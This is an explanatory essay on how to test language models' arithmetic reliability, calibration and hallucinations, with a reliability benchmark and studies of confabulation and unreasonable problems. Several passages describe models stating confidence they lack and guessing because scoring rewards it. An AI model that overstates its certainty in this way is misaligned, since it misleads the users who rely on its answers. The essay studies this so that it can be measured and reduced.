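DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could answer a dozen school problems at once with almost no loss of accuracy. On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions or made reasoning errors, and models generally did better on earlier questions. The problems in a batch were all different, so these results don't show whether a model would confuse Nina's 52 marbles with her earlier 9.

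None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026 on the same template instances both in separate conversations and within a single one. The 2025 results suggest that models that reason before answering should have little trouble with a few marble questions in a row, but that remains a prediction.

### A test that isolates the effect

A tester can measure the effect of repetition by asking the same final question after several different histories. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used a similar design for factual questions. Its conditions included no history, an earlier question with its correct answer, and an earlier question followed only by "I have noted the question." For the marble template, five histories would be enough:

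| History before the final question | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy in a fresh conversation |
| Nine marble questions with right answers | The total effect of the repeated template |
| The same nine questions, each followed by "Noted" | Interference from the earlier questions alone |
| The same nine questions with false answers | Whether wrong answers in the history do extra harm |
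| Nine unrelated sums of similar length, with answers | The effect of a long conversation in general |

The tester should write the earlier answers into the conversation history, so that every model sees the same ones, and should vary the order of the questions. Pan and colleagues rotated their questions so that each appeared once in every position. The tester should also run each final question several times.

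No two instances should have the same right answer. If the final question has 52 red marbles, 38 blue ones and 17 given away, none of the earlier answers should be 35, the right answer, or 69, 21 or 45, the likely wrong ones. The false answers should be wrong by different amounts. If all of them were 10 too high, a model might learn to add 10 and answer 45, which would look like the borrowing slip.

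Some wrong answers will match an earlier answer by coincidence. The fresh conversations show how often to expect this:

copying rate = share of answers matching the history − share of fresh answers matching the same numbers

If 12% of answers in shared conversations match and 2% in fresh conversations do, copying probably explains about 10 percentage points. A model can also mix the numbers of two questions. An answer of 49 would suggest that it subtracted the 3 in the first question from the current 52, so the script should list such combinations too.

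If accuracy recovers when "Noted" replaces the earlier answers, those answers caused the errors. If it doesn't recover, but the unrelated sums don't lower accuracy, the earlier marble questions are the more likely cause. Someone without a script can make the first comparison by pasting the failed question into several new conversations. If the model fails just as often there, the repetition didn't cause the errors.

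## Confidence, repeated runs and whether the errors are hallucinations

Rerunning a failed question in new conversations shows whether earlier turns caused the failure. It also measures the model's confidence, because answers tend to vary when confidence is low. This measure can differ sharply from the model's stated confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model gets the marble question with 52 red marbles and 17 given away, writes out its working, and answers 45. A tester can measure its confidence in three ways:

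- Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "I'm 95% sure."
- Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.
- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that end in the same answer.

The model might give its confidence as 95% and assign 45 a probability of 0.99, yet answer 45 in only four of ten reruns and 35 in the other six. These figures are compatible. The working already ends in "52 − 17 = 45" before the model writes its final answer, so the 0.99 mostly measures how reliably it copies its own result. The uncertainty came earlier, when the model generated the tens digit in its working. Agreement across reruns reflects that uncertainty because the model produces new working each time. The 95% is also text the model generated, and it need not match either of the other figures.

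Agreement between repeated runs can also mislead. With greedy sampling it is always 100%, even if another answer was almost as likely. Agreement is also high when a model consistently uses the same wrong method, as GPT-4 mostly did when it left Alice out of the count of sisters.

Wrong answers can also vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, they told the models to answer only if they knew. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave various wrong numbers, some as high as 6 and 7. Answering implied that the models knew, but the variation in their answers suggested that they didn't.

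### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Here is a made-up set of 100 answers to marble questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of the gaps weighted by each group's share of the answers, here 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and well calibrated in the second.

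Confidence can be well calibrated and still not help find errors. This model is right 69% of the time overall, so if it gave 69% as its confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the figure wouldn't show which answers to check. Changing the numbers is a good way to test for this problem. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% as the numbers get longer and the model's stated confidence stays at 95%, that confidence isn't responding to the difficulty of the sums.

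General claims about calibration differ. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be right. Both could be true, since multiple choice makes good calibration easier. The model picks from a few listed options and has no working of its own to copy from.

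Two results described earlier are more closely related to changing the numbers in a question. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained a probe that could usually predict from a model's internal state whether its sum would be right. In the tests with streams of changing values, models gave nearly all their wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. The tasks and models were different, but together the results suggest that a model can express no uncertainty even when its internal state could be used to predict an error.

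### Random slips and failures with particular numbers

Two models could each answer ten marble instances ten times and get 50 of the 100 answers right. The first might get every instance right in five of its ten runs, while the second gets five instances right every time and the remaining five wrong every time. Only the second model's errors depend on the numbers, and one run of each instance would not be enough to distinguish the two models.

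Two scores separate them. The first, pass@k, is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. For one question with a chance p of success on each independent attempt, the expected scores are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of being right four times in a row, and a chance above 99.99% of being right at least once in four attempts. The table compares random slips with failures on particular instances.

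| Pattern of results | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every instance | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Half the instances always right, half always wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% chance on every instance | 95% | over 99.99% | 81% |
| 95% of instances always right, 5% always wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A wide gap between the two scores indicates that the model's errors are random slips, while a narrow gap with imperfect accuracy indicates that it gets some instances wrong every time.

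Five reruns are often enough to check whether a single failure was bad luck. A model that solves the instance 60% of the time would fail all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The tester should not count the original failure, because the instance was chosen for having failed. A tester who checks 100 such instances should still expect about one to fail all five reruns by chance.

The reruns need some randomness in the sampling. At a temperature near zero, a model that slightly prefers the wrong digit will give it on nearly every run, which looks like a permanent inability. Even when the model really does fail on particular numbers, the tester has to find out why. The model may be unable to borrow when subtracting, for example, or may have rarely seen one of the numbers in training.

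### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around this difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants.

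*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code, and that passing a family requires answering each of its four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. A common way to score four attempts from six samples is to average over all 15 possible sets of four. With this method, one wrong answer out of six reduces a prompt's score to a third, because ten of the sets include that answer.

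The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% when one success in four was enough. When every answer had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. The difference between the lenient and strict scores, which Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

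Astra, the top-scoring model, failed about one in thirteen families, each of which requires 16 right answers. On a single attempt at a single prompt, it was wrong only 2.2% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the score by writing that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

Astra's errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. If it had a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on every attempt at every prompt, it would pass only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%. Its perfect lenient score suggests that it could sometimes solve even the families it failed. Its results are therefore a mixture of the two patterns in the table above. It was completely reliable on most families and succeeded on only some attempts in a few others.

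Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the failures had little to do with reading numbers in text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures appear in 79 of the 136 families (58%), so visual errors were disproportionately common. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols.

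The exam's variants change the wording, the objects or the layout while keeping the logic the same, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the numbers. A model that solves a seed but fails a variant may have failed because of a new phrase or a rearranged picture. General arithmetic makes up only 3 families, or 12 prompts. A stricter test of changed numbers could use the same scoring but replace the variants with instances of a single template.

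The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. For every seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below Astra's score across all the prompts.

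### Confabulations and semantic illusions

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed using repeated questioning to decide what kind of error a model has made. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, and they count an answer as confident unless it openly expresses doubt. After a wrong answer, they put the question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, none of which may add information. The results decide the label:

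- In a semantic illusion, at least one of these variations produces the right answer.
- In a confabulation, every response is wrong and none expresses doubt.
- If every response is wrong but at least one expresses doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty, which doesn't count as a hallucination.

The work on the Alice puzzle uses "confabulation" much more broadly than this, for any persuasive but faulty explanation. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

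Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They wrote 30 rewordings of each question and found that about ten were enough for stable labels. The table shows how the wrong answers divided with ten rewordings.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
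| With an added prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Allowing models to say they didn't know turned most of the confabulations into admissions of ignorance, but it barely changed the share of semantic illusions. A model that can sometimes find the right answer apparently doesn't treat its wrong answers as cases of not knowing.

The researchers also reran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Under the answer-only instructions, the seven that rely on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside facts corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The most useful measure of confidence depended on the type of error. The wording of the model's output was best for finding expressed uncertainty, and agreement across samples was best for correcting semantic illusions.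 Signals from the model's internal state were most useful for confabulations, since a confabulated answer contains no words of doubt.

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one rewording of the question correctly. For the typical question with that label, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. Luck can produce some of these labels, since a model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly would do so at least once in 30 independent attempts about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that further variations can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so their share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors for which the model can't produce the right answer.

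### Applying the split to changed numbers

The distinction works when the tester only rewords a question. If a model answers 45 to the marble question but correctly answers 35 when the tester replaces "gives away" with "hands over", the error is a semantic illusion. Changing 52 to 9, however, makes a new question with a different right answer, so answering it correctly doesn't count as recovering the answer to the original. A definition based on equivalent questions therefore doesn't cover changes to the numbers, the main tool of this kind of testing.

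Combining the two kinds of change is more informative. Suppose a model has confidently answered one instance incorrectly, and the tester tries both rewordings of it and new numbers in the original wording:

| Same numbers, reworded | New numbers, same wording | Label under the split | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right | Mostly right | Semantic illusion | A slip, or sensitivity to the wording |
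| Always wrong | Mostly right | Confabulation | Those particular numbers |
| Always wrong | Always wrong | Confabulation | The method, or something in the template |

The word "confabulation" covers both a subtraction the model can't do and a method it never gets right. Testing the model with new numbers is the only way to tell these errors apart.

Kim and colleagues link confabulation to knowledge that a model lacks or can't access. That makes sense when a model gets someone's birthday wrong, but the marble question includes every number the model needs, so a calculator would help more than looking up facts.

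The label also depends on whether the tester lets the model write out its working. An instruction to work step by step adds no facts, so it seems to be a permitted variation, but the experiment's answer-only instructions ruled it out. Writing out the steps makes arithmetic much more accurate, so many errors that look like confabulations without working would be labelled semantic illusions with it.

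### When the new numbers make a question unreasonable

Template scripts normally exclude impossible questions, such as one in which Nina gives away more marbles than she has. Ma, Dai and colleagues made such questions on purpose for *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (AAAI, 2026). They had DeepSeek-R1 edit problems from GSM8K, MATH and two competitions so that each contained a flaw, and people checked the results. The set has 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with its original. The flaws include missing information, contradictions, false assumptions, misused units and absurd situations.

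DeepSeek-V3 graded the responses. It gave one point for a clear explanation of the flaw, half a point for a partial explanation, and zero for missing the flaw.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Score on flawed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.5% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 26.7% |

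Qwen2.5-Math-7B did poorly even though it solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o did. Ma and colleagues infer that a model can be good at solving problems without being in the habit of questioning them. Reasoning models noticed more flaws, but some of them also went over the same points repeatedly without making progress. One response ran to more than 14,000 tokens of corrections and second thoughts.

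In the paper's leading example, the model read the changed number and used it correctly, although Ma and colleagues treat its answer as unreasonable. Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to a daughter, which leaves $800. In the flawed version, Zaid donates three-quarters of the rest, and the model answers −$200, a natural way to say that Zaid is $200 short. A model that had ignored the change would have answered $800.

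The paper's description of these answers as confident is also weak evidence of confidence, because the experiments measured none of the three kinds described above. A model that doesn't mention a flaw wouldn't necessarily say it was certain of its answer. The score is also hard to interpret because it combines full and partial credit. GPT-4o's 60.7% could mean that it fully explained about 61% of the flaws and missed the rest, or that it fully explained 21% and got half credit for partly noticing the others. DeepSeek-V3 was itself one of the models tested, so it graded its own responses.

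The paper reports that 40.9% of the problems overall are self-contradictory, but that figure is the simple average of the shares in four sources of very different sizes. Weighting each source by its number of problems gives about 29%.

A further experiment shows that some models could detect more flaws than they usually did. When Ma and colleagues added the instruction "Please solve these problems with criticism", Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed versions of GSM8K and MATH problems rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the originals fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. Accuracy on the originals matters because models can also treat sound questions as flawed, as two did after miscalculating on GSM-Symbolic. The study's models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

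### Why training rewards a guess

Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue that models produce confident falsehoods because training and testing reward guessing. They made the argument in a 2025 paper and again in a version published by *Nature* in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them. They then prove that:

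err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the sorting gets wrong. V and E are the sets of plausible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If the last two terms are close to zero and the sorting gets 10% of statements wrong, at least about 20% of the model's output will be wrong.

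Birthdays are the clearest case because they follow no pattern and each has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns what happens after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it scores better on average by always guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the expected score from guessing would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination would be enough,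 because the many ordinary tests would still reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

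This account explains why a model that is unsure of 52 − 17 gives a number anyway. The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports that explanation, since permission to say "I don't know" removed most of the confabulations about facts. But the account doesn't explain why a model fails with 52 and succeeds with 9. Its prediction about facts that appear only once doesn't apply to subtraction, because subtraction follows a rule, and a model that has learned the rule needn't make any minimum number of errors. A model with no internal sign of doubt would also have no basis for abstaining, however its answers were scored.

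### Whether every error is a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as only one kind of error, plausible falsehoods. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, defines hallucinations more loosely as any false information that a language model outputs.

The two definitions classify many wrong sums alike, because wrong answers such as 45 for 52 − 17 are often plausible. Kim and colleagues instead count "45" as a hallucination but not "probably 45, but I'm not sure", even though the subtraction is just as wrong. They argue that the distinction matters in practice because a hedge gives the reader a reason to check, unlike a flat statement. In their survey of 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 said that the field should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had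 done so.

The strongest reason to use "hallucination" narrowly is that different errors need different remedies. Rewarding a model for abstaining may reduce guessing, and looking up a fact helps when the model doesn't know it. Neither would have helped Claude 3 Opus with the Alice puzzle, where it restated the family correctly and then confidently gave Alice's brother the wrong number of sisters. If testers record the answer, any expression of doubt and how often the answer recurs, instead of only the label "hallucination", readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.
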